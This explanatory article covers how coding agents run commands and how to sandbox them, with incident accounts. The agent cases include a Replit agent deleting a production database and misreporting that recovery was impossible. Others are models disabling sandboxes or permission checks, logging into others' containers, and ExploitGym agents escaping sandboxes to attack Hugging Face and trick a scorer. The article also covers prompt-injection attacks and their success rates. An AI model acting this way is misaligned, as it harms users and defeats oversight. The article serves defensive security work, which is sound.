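# Isolating language models from the shell and system APIs in development environments

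## How a model's output becomes a command on a computer

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model together with the program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands to do programming work. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing login test", and the agent searches the project, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. It usually runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions, so a wrong command can delete or disclose anything the developer could.

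Isolation places enforced limits between what the model writes and what the computer does. The limits apply to the shell (the program that takes typed commands and starts other programs) and to the operating system underneath it. The host is the machine these limits protect, including its files, accounts and running programs. The workspace is the project folder in which the agent may work.

### The model and the harness

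A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of how OpenAI connected its models to a computer, says that a model on its own "can only propose shell commands". An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, sends it text, reads the reply and carries out the actions requested in the reply. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a feature to a large code base, runs the tests and submits the change for review. The harness in this example sequences the steps, validates outputs and manages failures.

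Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer of the harness specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model determines when to use them. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the operation and supplies its inputs. The model never receives the code behind a tool, only its description and, later, its result. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Shell commands and file edits run wherever the harness is set up to run them, which for a coding agent is often the laptop of the developer using it.

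### One tool call, from request to result

When a developer asks a coding agent to run a Python project's tests, the harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the limits in force, the current folder and finally the developer's message. The tools in Bolin's example are a shell, a planning tool, a web search and a weather forecast. The forecast comes from an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The shell's entry is a few lines long, with a name, a one-sentence description and parameters that include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

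The model replies with a tool call that names the tool `shell` and gives the command `pytest`, a common program that finds and runs a Python project's tests. The host has not run the command yet.

The harness parses the reply, extracts the command and has the operating system start a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The harness uses system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, the classic sequence is `fork`, which copies the current process, followed by `execve`, which replaces the program inside the copy with a new one. According to the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*, `execve` takes the new program's path, its arguments and a list of environment variables, which are named values such as the user's home folder.

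Some harnesses run every command in the same shell, while others start a new process for each. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* keeps a single shell process alive, so the current folder and variables carry over between commands. It writes each command to the shell's input, followed by an instruction to print a unique marker, so that the harness can detect where the output ends. Claude Code, according to Anthropic, runs each command in a separate process, and a variable set in one command is gone in the next. The difference matters for isolation because new limits can be set on each new process, whereas a long-lived shell keeps whatever state earlier commands left in it.

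One word of model output, `pytest`, can lead to many thousands of system calls. Once running, `pytest` opens the project's files, writes temporary ones, and may start further processes or connect to a database. The kernel allows or denies each call. The model takes no part in this, and the harness mostly waits.

When the tests finish, the harness collects the printed output, shortens it if it is long (Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters by default), and appends it to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation to the model again, and the model writes either another tool call or a closing message to the developer. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

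Returning command output to the model creates another security problem. Test output joins the developer's instructions in the prompt, and it may contain text from any source, such as an error message from a downloaded library, a comment in someone else's code, or a web page that a test fetched. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats such text as an instruction, although its user did not give it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar general-purpose agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in one shared context. They excluded coding agents because they consider them more tightly controlled, but the Codex loop also appends tool output to the prompt. They conclude that designers should treat the model as completely untrusted, because they see no prospect of making models reliably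 resistant to prompt injection in the foreseeable future. A designer who accepts this has to consider what would happen if the model wrote the most harmful command it could.

### What the new process inherits

Once `pytest` runs, it can by default do nearly everything the developer can. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a new process receives copies of its parent's user and group identifiers, which the kernel uses to decide which files the process may access. Loading a new program normally leaves these identifiers unchanged, unless the program is marked to run with its owner's rights. Files that the parent had open stay open unless the parent marked them to be closed. According to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, the new process also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. It also uses the same network connection,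 including any company network that the laptop has joined.

The developer starts the harness from a terminal, so the harness and `pytest` both run under the developer's user account. The kernel applies the same permissions to a test run whether the model requested it or the developer typed the command.

Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has only because of the account it runs under, whether or not its task needs them. A test run needs to read the workspace and write some temporary files. Through ambient authority, it can also read every other project on the machine, the private keys in the home folder and the browser's stored data. Under the opposing principle, least privilege, a program holds only the rights its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*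 in 1975. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that they expanded a list Saltzer had drawn up a year earlier from work on Multics, an early multi-user system.

Environment variables are the easiest part of the inheritance to cut, because the program that calls `execve` chooses which ones to pass on. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex setting that passes all variables, none, or a core set to the programs Codex starts. The core set consists of basics such as the search path, home folder and language, according to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026). Codex passed only the core set by default until Bolin (2025), in *feat*, a change to the Codex source code, switched the default to all variables, arguing that the smaller set had been "too clever". Codex also has a filter that drops variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter checks only names,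 so it would miss a password in a variable called DATABASE_URL.

Running the tests under an account other than the developer's is harder. The tests have to read the developer's files, so someone has to decide, file by file or folder by folder, what the other account may access.

### Why a shell differs from a narrow tool

Claude Code's Edit tool is an example of a narrow tool. It replaces existing text in a file with new text, and it fails unless the call gives the old text exactly as it appears in the file. The old text must also appear only once, unless the call is set to replace every occurrence. The harness can therefore determine the call's full effect on the file before carrying it out.

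A shell command does not give the harness this knowledge. The shell can start nearly every program on the machine, and those programs can use nearly every operating system interface available to the account. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, call the shell a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install packages, run programs and write new tools. They gave seven models a virtual computer with only a shell, a file editor and a way to signal that the task was finished. In one chemistry task, a model given only compound names installed a Java runtime and a library for converting those names into molecular structures, though neither was on its tool list.

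The same experiments suggest why developers are reluctant to withhold the shell. GPT-5's score in mathematics rose from 87.8 to 97.9 when it had the virtual computer, although the smallest model's score fell from 46.0 to 32.5. Cheng and colleagues tested the models only with and without the computer, so the results do not show whether a set of narrow tools would have done as well. The shell also tends to replace narrower tools. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code omits its file-search tools by default, and the model searches through the shell instead. Claude Code restores the search tools if the developer removes the shell.

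Pirch and colleagues recommend that file writes, network access and other sensitive operations go through narrow interfaces rather than unrestricted command execution. This works well for edits but less well for running tests, because `pytest` executes whatever code the test files contain, including code the agent has just written. Even if a designer replaced the shell with a `run_tests` tool that took no inputs, so that the model could request nothing else, the tests could still read the home folder or open a network connection.

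### Five places for a check

Between the model's output and its final effect there are five places where a designer can put a check.

| Place | Who or what does the checking | What there is to go on when the agent runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The harness, before the model writes anything | Whether this task needs a shell at all |
| Rule on the call | The harness, after parsing the reply | The text `pytest` and the folder |
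| Approval | The developer, or an automatic reviewer | The same text, with whatever context the harness displays |
| Operating system | The kernel, while the tests run | Each file, process or connection that the tests try to open |
| Remote service | The service that the tests contact | The request and the credential that came with it |

The table deliberately omits instructions to the model because they don't enforce anything. Codex, for example, includes a message in every prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should request permission. This message helps a well-behaved model avoid pointless attempts, but later text in the same conversation can override it.

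A tool list is the bluntest of the five. If the harness offers no shell and rejects calls to tools it did not offer, nothing the model writes will produce a shell command. The agent then cannot run the tests unless it gets a separate tool for them.

Rules applied to each tool call give finer control, but they check only the text of the command. Anthropic publishes a sample rule that permits nine programs, including `ls`, `cat` and `find`, and rejects the symbols that join commands together. Anthropic notes that the rule misses a joining symbol with no spaces around it. The rule also permits `find`, which can delete files and start other programs. Anthropic calls the rule a tripwire for obvious mistakes and relies on a container or virtual machine around the whole session for the real control. OpenAI's *Local shell* presents sandboxing and strict lists as alternatives, though OpenAI goes on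 to strongly recommend sandboxing. Anthropic's ranking of isolation above rules is the better guide for the test run, because knowing that the command is `pytest` reveals almost nothing about what the tests will do.

Human approval has the same weakness as a rule, because the word `pytest` doesn't show a person what the tests will do unless they also read the test files. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier answers most approval prompts for the developer. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for approval and operating-system limits, so a developer can let the agent run without pausing while still confining its writes to the workspace, or remove the confinement and rely on approvals alone.

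The operating system is the first place where a check applies to what the tests do, regardless of the command's name. A sandbox is an enforced limit on what a process and everything it starts can read, write and connect to. If it allows access only to the workspace, the tests can't read a private key stored outside it. Network limits often also require an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox through which all outgoing traffic must pass. Xu and colleagues write that in OpenAI's hosted containers, the proxy also adds the real credentials to requests for approved destinations, and the container holds only placeholders.

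A remote service checks the credential sent with a request but has little information about the machine that sent it. If the tests use the developer's access token, the service will treat requests from the tests as the developer's. If the token only allows reading from one code repository, the service will refuse a write even if every check on the laptop has failed.

According to Bolin, as of January 2026 the Codex sandbox applied only to Codex's own shell tool, and MCP servers had to enforce their own limits. The harness starts many of these servers on the developer's machine, under the developer's account. A call to one can therefore pass through the tool list, the rules and the approval, and then run with full ambient authority.

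Computer security has long judged such checks against the reference monitor, a check that every action must pass and that the program it controls cannot alter. Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent* credits the idea to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. Rules and approvals inside the harness meet neither condition. They are applied once to the command and not to the system calls that follow. The harness also runs under the same account as the commands it starts. Codex, for example, keeps its settings in a file in the developer's home folder, which a command with the developer's full rights could rewrite. The kernel comes much closer to the standard, because nearly every attempt to read stored data has to go through it and an ordinary process cannot change it. But without a sandbox, the only policy the kernel enforces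 is the developer's own set of permissions.

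## Why a development machine needs isolation

Developers tend to treat their own machines as the safe place for mistakes, because customers never meet a bug that the team fixes before release. A coding agent weakens that assumption, since it can send data out, delete a database or publish a package while the project is still half-written. The argument for isolating it during development has four premises:

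1. The agent reads text that strangers can write.
2. The model sometimes follows instructions in that text, and sometimes does damage with no attacker involved.
3. Development machines hold private keys, cloud tokens, publishing rights and routes to production systems.
4. Without isolation, the agent can use all of these.

If all four premises are true, harm can start in development, before any of the agent's code reaches a user. The last premise follows from ambient authority, and the other three depend on facts about projects, models and machines.

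### Text that strangers can write

Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public code repository, and an agent told to fix that issue starts by reading what the reporter wrote. Third-party packages bring in more text, and a JavaScript project often installs hundreds of packages that its developers never picked. Web server logs are a less obvious source. They typically record the addresses that visitors request and the browser names sent with those requests, and visitors control both. A developer who asks the agent to explain last night's errors therefore shows it text that any visitor to the site could have written.

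Working on private code reduces this exposure but doesn't end it. The agent still reads package documentation and searches the web for error messages, and a company's internal issue tracker may contain text that staff pasted from customers' emails.

Packages also contain code, and some installers run a script from the package with the developer's permissions as soon as it arrives. A malicious package can therefore do damage without misleading any model. Developers faced this risk long before coding agents existed, but agents add to it by choosing and installing packages themselves, as a model did in the chemistry task that Cheng and colleagues described.

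### How often models follow injected text

Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a report on the tests it ran before release, covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), prompt injection had a success rate of 0.41 percent in coding tasks. The simulated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and changed its approach in response to the model.

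*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, has rates for two other kinds of tool use: computer use, where the model operates a whole desktop, and browser use, where it works through web pages.

| Model | Task | Test conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
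| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | One attempt, extended thinking on | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt, extended thinking on | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use | No safeguards around the model | 0.68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use | With safeguards | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser use | No safeguards around the model | 80.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser use | With safeguards | 7.43% |

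The coding rows aren't directly comparable with the others because the attacker had more attempts. Within each task the improvement is large, about fortyfold for computer use between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it has not been steady. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests, although Mythos 5 had the best result until then on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, resistance to injection improved again in that version.

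So the newest models rarely follow injected text in tests, but they do sometimes follow it.

### Damage with no attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which hosts development environments. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

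The agent's development environment gave it write access to live data. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing enforced it. With a separate development database, the deletion would have been only a nuisance. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

OpenAI saw smaller cases among its own staff in 2026. It replayed a set of internal sessions in which a model had taken unwanted actions, using a new monitoring system. The monitor caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In one, the model started a second copy of Codex with approvals and sandboxing switched off so that it could use a command-line tool for an issue tracker, though the task did not require this. In another, the model found that a resource had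 disappeared and logged in to its user's other running containers. It also tried to log in to other employees' containers, but failed.

A third case shows ambient authority. After several file searches hung and every shell command stalled, the model ran a command that kills every process its account is allowed to kill. On a developer's laptop, that could include an editor with unsaved work, a local database and the harness. If the agent had run in a sandbox with its own set of processes, the same command would have killed only processes the agent had started.

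In each of these cases, the model was trying to finish its task and used whatever rights were available, without needing a hostile instruction. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes similar behaviour in Anthropic's models. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, it started further agents with their permission checks disabled. A permission check is weak if the model can disable it for another agent, even if it rarely does so.

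### What a development machine can reach

Developers need more access than most employees because they install software, publish packages and repair live systems. Two attacks in the summer of 2025 targeted that access through coding agents.

In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it in the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension. The change contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the change from running and that it had not altered any customer's systems.

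If the agent had run, it would have had access to the developer's local files and any cloud credentials on the machine. Confining its writes to the workspace would have protected files elsewhere, and without cloud credentials it could not have deleted cloud resources. Amazon's own access rules also failed, because a token in its build system had more permissions than it needed, and the outsider used that token to get the change in. Because the hostile text arrived inside the product, filtering the web pages and issues the agent read would not have protected a team from it.

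The following month, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used build tool, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The altered versions were available for about five hours, and installing one ran a script that collected access tokens, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. It also looked for coding agents on the machine, started them with their permission prompts switched off, and instructed them to search for valuable files.

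The script had the same access as the developer's account. It also chose the agents' settings, so a sandbox that the agent's harness turns on by default would have offered no protection. Isolation had to cover the installation itself and block reads of the home folder. A network allowlist alone might have failed, because the uploads went to GitHub, which most developers would have allowed.

In a comparable compromise in 2026, altered npm packages from the TanStack project affected two OpenAI employees' devices, according to Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT context handling for sensitive conversations*. OpenAI replaced its code-signing certificates, which let a user's computer verify that a program comes from OpenAI, and Mac users had until June 12 to update their applications. The account mentions no coding agent, so it is evidence about what development machines can reach, not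 about how models behave. A company has far less reason to replace its signing keys after such a compromise if the machines that install public packages cannot access them.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The largest case so far began in a test environment and involved no outside attacker. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the safety group Redwood Research on a second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day.

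OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes with no internet access and no approved way to communicate. The one deliberate opening let agents install software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could fetch the packages from the internet.

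Agents turned the package service into both a message board and a way onto the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Using previously unknown security flaws and credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, they obtained limited private data. In other activity up to July 19, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

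Much of the pressure to cheat came from tasks that appeared impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR, which read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their results.

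Some agents recognised that they were outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. The second agent had no authority to approve anything, and its message had the same effect as an injected instruction. Other agents declined to take part.

Several limits could have changed the outcome. If each sandbox had received a read-only copy of the packages it needed, from a service with no outward connection, agents would have lost that meeting place and route to the internet, though they might have found others. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers get. In tests after the incident, the production version of ChatGPT's harness and instructions cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have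 alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation. The METR report does not provide an outside check on the estimate, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a short summary with the same title.

People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access. When the package service went down in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know how serious this activity was. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

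An ordinary developer is unlikely to see anything on this scale. The main model was an unusually persistent research system that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran in enormous numbers with reduced safeguards. But the opening it used is common. Nearly every development machine needs a package service, and a sandbox that blocks the internet but allows access to that service depends on the service's security. Other AI companies are affected too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

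### Training without live internet access

OpenAI tightened its research sandboxes after July, but another agent got out in September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, an agent training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot on September 20 through a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

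On October 23, OpenAI set out a stricter design in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier (most capable) models no longer have live internet access during training. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that they work with a stored version of the web instead. OpenAI restated the rule on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 reports that training now runs inside three layers: a sandbox that restricts the model's rights, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

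OpenAI had its strongest models attack these layers. The findings in its October post include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, and it now monitors such models in nearly all uses.

The offline rule applies to training, and most development work could not follow it in full. OpenAI's employees use new models that can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk, and that at this stage it relies more on the model's training, automatic classifiers and monitoring than on isolation. A developer's laptop is closer to this arrangement than to the offline cluster. However, few companies can monitor every model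 output as OpenAI does, so most depend more on limits they can set on the machine.

### Objections to isolating development work

An everyday laptop usually has something worth stealing on it, though many developers would say theirs doesn't. People forget what they have accumulated, such as logged-in browser sessions, a publishing token from an old project, or a connection to the office network. The Nx script looked for leftovers like these. A rented computer with a copy of public code, no credentials and no route to a company network gives an agent very little to misuse, so working on one is already a form of isolation.

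Even a machine with nothing worth stealing can be useful to an attacker if it can reach the internet. During the July incident, one agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, to look for solutions. OpenAI reports that the agent found nothing helpful, but it had gained a base for later attacks. The agents' sandboxes did not contain the Hugging Face credentials, which the agents found on the public internet once they could reach it. Removing secrets from a machine therefore protects its owner more than it protects others, who also need the machine's outgoing connections to be limited.

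Version control can't undo everything an agent might do. Git, the most common version control system, makes it easy to reverse a bad edit to a committed file, which is a good reason to let agents edit freely inside the workspace. But it doesn't cover uncommitted work, files Git is configured to ignore, or databases. Lemkin recovered the Replit data from the platform's backups rather than Git, despite the agent's statement that recovery was impossible. The local Git history is also a folder on the same disk as the code, so an agent with an unrestricted shell can delete both. A copy on a remote server survives only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to overwrite that copy.

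Disclosure is harder to reverse than deletion. Once someone has copied a private key, restoring the original file doesn't help, and the owner has to revoke the key and issue a new one. After the July attack, Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Git also cannot remove a malicious package from the machines of people who have already installed it.

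The best argument against isolation is that newer models resist prompt injection well enough. When 80 percent of injection attacks succeeded, an agent that browsed hostile pages was close to unusable without protection. If less than 1 percent succeed, a developer might reasonably ask whether a sandbox is worth the failed builds and lost time.

Even a low success rate can give an attacker a good chance over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At Mythos Preview's rate of 0.43 percent for a single attempt in computer use, an attacker would have about a 35 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent. The true figure is lower if the model fails only in a few unusual situations, because repeating the attack elsewhere adds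 little, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Most developers will never face a hundred attempts, but the maintainer of a popular package can put the same text in front of many agents at once. At 0.43 percent, 10,000 agents would mean about 43 compromised machines.

A test with no successes does not rule out a small true success rate. In browser tests, Mythos Preview had one success in 148 without safeguards and none with them. If the tests were independent, zero successes in 148 would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 2 percent.

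Resistance to injection also doesn't prevent damage when there is no attacker. The Replit agent, the model that killed every process and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not following a stranger's text when they went wrong. Greater ability may make such cases worse, since the July agents succeeded by combining flaws that a weaker model would not have found. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI holds that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm from models in training. Released models have had more safety training, and their resistance may well be enough for a short task on a machine with no credentials. On a laptop with publishing rights and a route to production, a rare failure can still do more harm than years of minor inconvenience from a sandbox. Reading every command before it runs protects the machine only if developers still read carefully after a hundred prompts.

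## What runs inside the boundary and what stays outside

A sandbox makes much of that reading unnecessary, but it limits only the programs inside it, and a coding agent involves more programs than the shell. Suppose the failing login test belongs to a small Python web shop, stored in a folder called `shop` on a developer's laptop. The agent runs the tests through the shell and edits the code through the harness's file tool. After each edit, a hook (a command the harness runs automatically at a set point) tidies the file's layout. An MCP server fetches the bug report from the company's issue tracker. The developer has the same folder open in an editor, where an extension checks the code. The tests also need a database, which runs in a container. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host's kernel. Docker, a background service with wide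 rights over the machine, manages the container.

The laptop also holds another client's code, a private key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, and the login that the harness uses to reach the model.

A designer can put the boundary around each shell command, around the whole harness, or around a remote machine used instead of the laptop. This choice determines which programs run under limits and which secrets they can reach.

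### Around each shell command

A command sandbox restricts the processes that the harness starts to run a shell command, while the harness keeps the developer's full permissions. Claude Code and Codex both include such a sandbox, and neither needs a container for it.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to Anthropic, once the developer turns it on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds, and they cannot connect directly to the network. A faulty test can then damage the shop's code but not the other client's. The same limits apply to a malicious package that the agent installs through the shell.

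Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. The shop's tests could open the other client's code and the private key, though the network limits make it harder to send them anywhere. The sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's own credential file, but a developer who also wants to stop them from reading it needs to block reads explicitly. One setting blocks reads of the home folder and other places with personal files but leaves the project readable.

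Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover the built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, or small helpers such as the program that fetches an access key. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described the file tools as outside the sandbox in May 2026, and Anthropic still listed file tools, MCP servers and hooks as uncovered in November.

The file and web tools follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. A sandbox entry that stops the tests from reading a password file does not stop the file tool. A permission rule that denies the file tool access to that file is better, because Claude Code also applies the rule to sandboxed commands. Hooks and MCP servers are harder to cover because they are programs with the developer's full rights. A flaw in the issue-tracker server puts the private key at risk even when every test runs under tight limits.

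By default, a sandboxed command cannot connect directly to a server running outside the sandbox on the same laptop, so tests that use the shop's database fail until the developer makes an exception. On a Mac, one setting allows the connection, but it also allows connections to every other local service. That setting has no effect on Linux, where Anthropic suggests running the command outside the sandbox, which gives the tests the developer's full rights. Tests on Linux can avoid this by starting their own small database, because a sandboxed command can reach servers that it started itself.

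Docker commands do not work inside the sandbox. A developer can exempt Docker by name, but it then runs with full rights and may read its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit.

Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, usually after an approval. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A separate setting turns off each behaviour. Claude Code still has no command sandbox on native Windows, although Anthropic said in May that one was planned.

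A repository can carry its own Claude Code settings, and some of them loosen the sandbox. Since version 2.1.285, a project can no longer re-enable unlimited retries after the developer has forbidden them in personal settings. The project's other exceptions still apply unless the developer forbids retries through a command-line option or an administrator forbids them for the whole organisation.

### Codex's modes and protected folders

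Codex turns its command sandbox on by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three common modes:

- In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In workspace-write mode, the default for local work, it can edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there.
- Full-access mode, which the settings call `danger-full-access`, removes the limits on files and network.

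Codex's workspace-write mode keeps the network off unless the developer turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

Codex restricts reading almost as little as Claude Code does. OpenAI says Codex can read files almost anywhere in its default mode, so the shop's tests could again open the private key. However, Codex's sandbox covers more of the harness than Claude Code's does, because it applies to the built-in file operations as well as to the commands that Codex starts.

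Even in a writable workspace, Codex keeps the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. The first holds the project's history and Git's settings, and the other two hold settings and instructions for agents. Within `.git`, Claude Code blocks changes only to Git's configuration and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. Claude Code also blocks changes to its own settings, to shell startup files in the project folder, and to the folders where the VS Code and JetBrains editors keep project settings. A developer cannot exempt any of these paths individually.

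Codex's rule stops a sandboxed command from deleting the local history, but it also stops ordinary commits, which have to write to `.git`. Claude Code's rule allows commits but also lets a sandboxed command damage the history. As of June 2026, Codex's default list did not include editor settings, so a team that uses VS Code should add them.

By July, Codex also had a beta version of permission profiles, which are meant to replace the modes. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile as a named set of file and network rules, and lists built-in profiles for read-only, workspace and full access. A custom profile can deny access to the whole disk, then allow reads of the few system folders that common tools need and writes in the workspace. With such a profile, the shop's tests could not access the private key or the other client's code.

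OpenAI recommends building on the workspace profile, because one written from scratch can lack its protections for folders such as `.codex`. If any settings file that Codex loads still contains the old mode setting, Codex normally uses that setting instead of the profile, so a strict profile might never take effect.

Profiles do not cover MCP servers, connectors to other applications, or browser control. The gap Bolin described in January therefore remained in July, but developers can sandbox a server themselves. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), published in November, includes an example of sandboxing an MCP server with the `codex sandbox` command.

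Commands can be isolated in a separate system instead of by the laptop's own operating system. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes from the company Prime Radiant that leave the harness on the host and send its commands to a separate small Linux system. In one version, that system is a computer emulated inside an ordinary program. It connects to anything else only through an egress proxy and the folders the developer shares. In the example with Pi, another coding agent, the developer turns off Pi's own tools so that file edits also go through the sandbox.

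Willison's team considered putting the whole agent inside the boundary but decided against it. With the agent outside, commands cannot alter it or its immediate surroundings or access its login, and the boundary is easier to audit. But any hook or MCP server that the harness starts still runs on the host, so this design suits harnesses with few extensions.

### Around the whole harness

When the harness itself runs inside the boundary, hooks and local MCP servers come under the same limits as the tests. Anthropic compares several ways of doing this. Its sandbox runtime, still in beta, applies the command sandbox's operating-system limits to all of Claude Code. A development container holds the harness and the project's tools and shares the project folder with the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives the strongest separation.

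If the developer shares only the `shop` folder with the container, the other client's code and the private key aren't in it, so the developer doesn't have to remember to block them. For sessions that skip permission prompts, Anthropic tells developers to put the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or the runtime. It considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work.

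Running the harness inside the container puts its login credentials there too. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. Limiting network access reduces the risk, but the container still needs to reach the model service.

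Docker Sandboxes runs agents in microVMs (small virtual machines built to start quickly) and can keep the credential outside them. Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, set this up for an agent called Command Code. A proxy outside the microVM adds the real key to the agent's requests, as in OpenAI's hosted containers. Code inside the microVM may still be able to use the service through the proxy during the session.

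Developers can also run a command sandbox inside the container. If that inner sandbox blocks reads of the login, the harness can still use the login but the tests cannot read it. Codex's example container includes the program needed for an inner sandbox, but some container configurations prevent it from working. In a container without special privileges, Claude Code needs a weaker version of its sandbox. Anthropic advises using this version only when the container already provides enough isolation.

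A microVM from Docker Sandboxes has its own Docker service, so the shop's database can run inside the boundary with the tests. Connecting an ordinary container to the host's Docker service would undo most of the isolation, because that connection effectively grants access to the host.

Settings that persist after a session are another weak point. Claude Code has to write to its configuration folder while it runs, and under the sandbox runtime that folder is usually the developer's own. Anthropic warns that a session with write access to certain files there could add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that would take effect without the sandbox's limits the next time the developer starts Claude Code normally. It advises blocking writes to those files and reviewing every writable path after an unattended run.

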